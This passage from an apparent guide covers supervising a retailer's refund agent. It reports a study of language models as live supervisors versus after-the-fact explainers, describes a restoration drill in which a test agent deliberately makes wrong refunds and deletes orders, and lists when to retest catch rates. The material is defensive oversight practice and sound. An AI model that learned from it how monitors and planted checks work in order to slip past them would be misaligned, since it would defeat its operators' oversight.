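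GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards, but it was the weakest of the five at preventing them. On the 62 failing runs, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it knew the outcome and by 30.6 points when it supervised live, before the deduction. Its live interventions tended to come early and make the agent read a document or an order, so the agent could still make its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear gap between the two tests, so the finding may not apply widely.

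The study used only language models as supervisors, so it has no results about people, but its method could be used to test them. The retailer could show its clerks good and bad runs in a test copy of its system, let them change one action, and have the agent continue with and without the change. It might find that the clerk who explains past mistakes best isn't the best at preventing new ones. The five-point deduction is arbitrary, and the retailer could deduct its own costs instead, such as $20 for each wrongful refusal.

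### Restoration drills

Before each replay, the software that Canale and Soulis built checks that the restored environment reproduces every recorded result exactly. A company should be just as strict with its backups, because a message that a restoration has finished doesn't prove that the data is complete. A restoration drill rehearses the whole recovery on a separate copy of the system. The retailer's could go as follows:

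1. A test agent makes 60 wrong refunds and deletes some orders.
2. A clerk presses the stop button, and a colleague times how long the test payments continue.
3. The on-call engineer restores last night's backup from written instructions, without asking the agent or the person who wrote them.
4. A finance clerk compares the restored orders with the payment system to find the refunds that the backup lacks.
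5. The managers correct the payments and the stock record, and draft messages to customers.
6. An engineer who took no part compares the result with the correct records.

The retailer knows exactly what the test agent did, so it can calculate what share of all the harm was repaired, counting harm that staff failed to find. The drill can also expose impractical plans. If the finance clerk has to match 1,000 refunds by hand at a minute each, the fourth step takes nearly 17 hours. At least one drill should take place while the usual engineer is away, to test the deputy.

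### When to test again

A catch rate applies only to the combination of model, tools, clerks and workload for which it was measured. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats any change to the model, its instructions or the software around it as a reason for reassessment. It also recommends a separate record for each type of action, since hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely change passwords.

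| What changes | What the retailer tests again |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | A fresh sample of the agent's refunds, and planted copies of any new kind of mistake |
| A new tool, such as one that issues store credit | Whether refusals block it and whether its effects can be undone. Clerks review every use until it has a record |
| More work, such as 120 held refunds a day instead of 80 | Planted errors at the new workload |
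| A new prompt or new clerks | Planted errors, and the share of good refunds that clerks refuse |
| A new payment or hosting provider | The stop button and a restoration drill |

At one planted error a day, a full test takes two months, and a new model may arrive before it ends. The retailer could keep the old model until the test is over. If it has to switch sooner, it could give its clerks 20 planted errors over 20 days, based on the new model's mistakes, and lower the agent's refund cap until the results are in.
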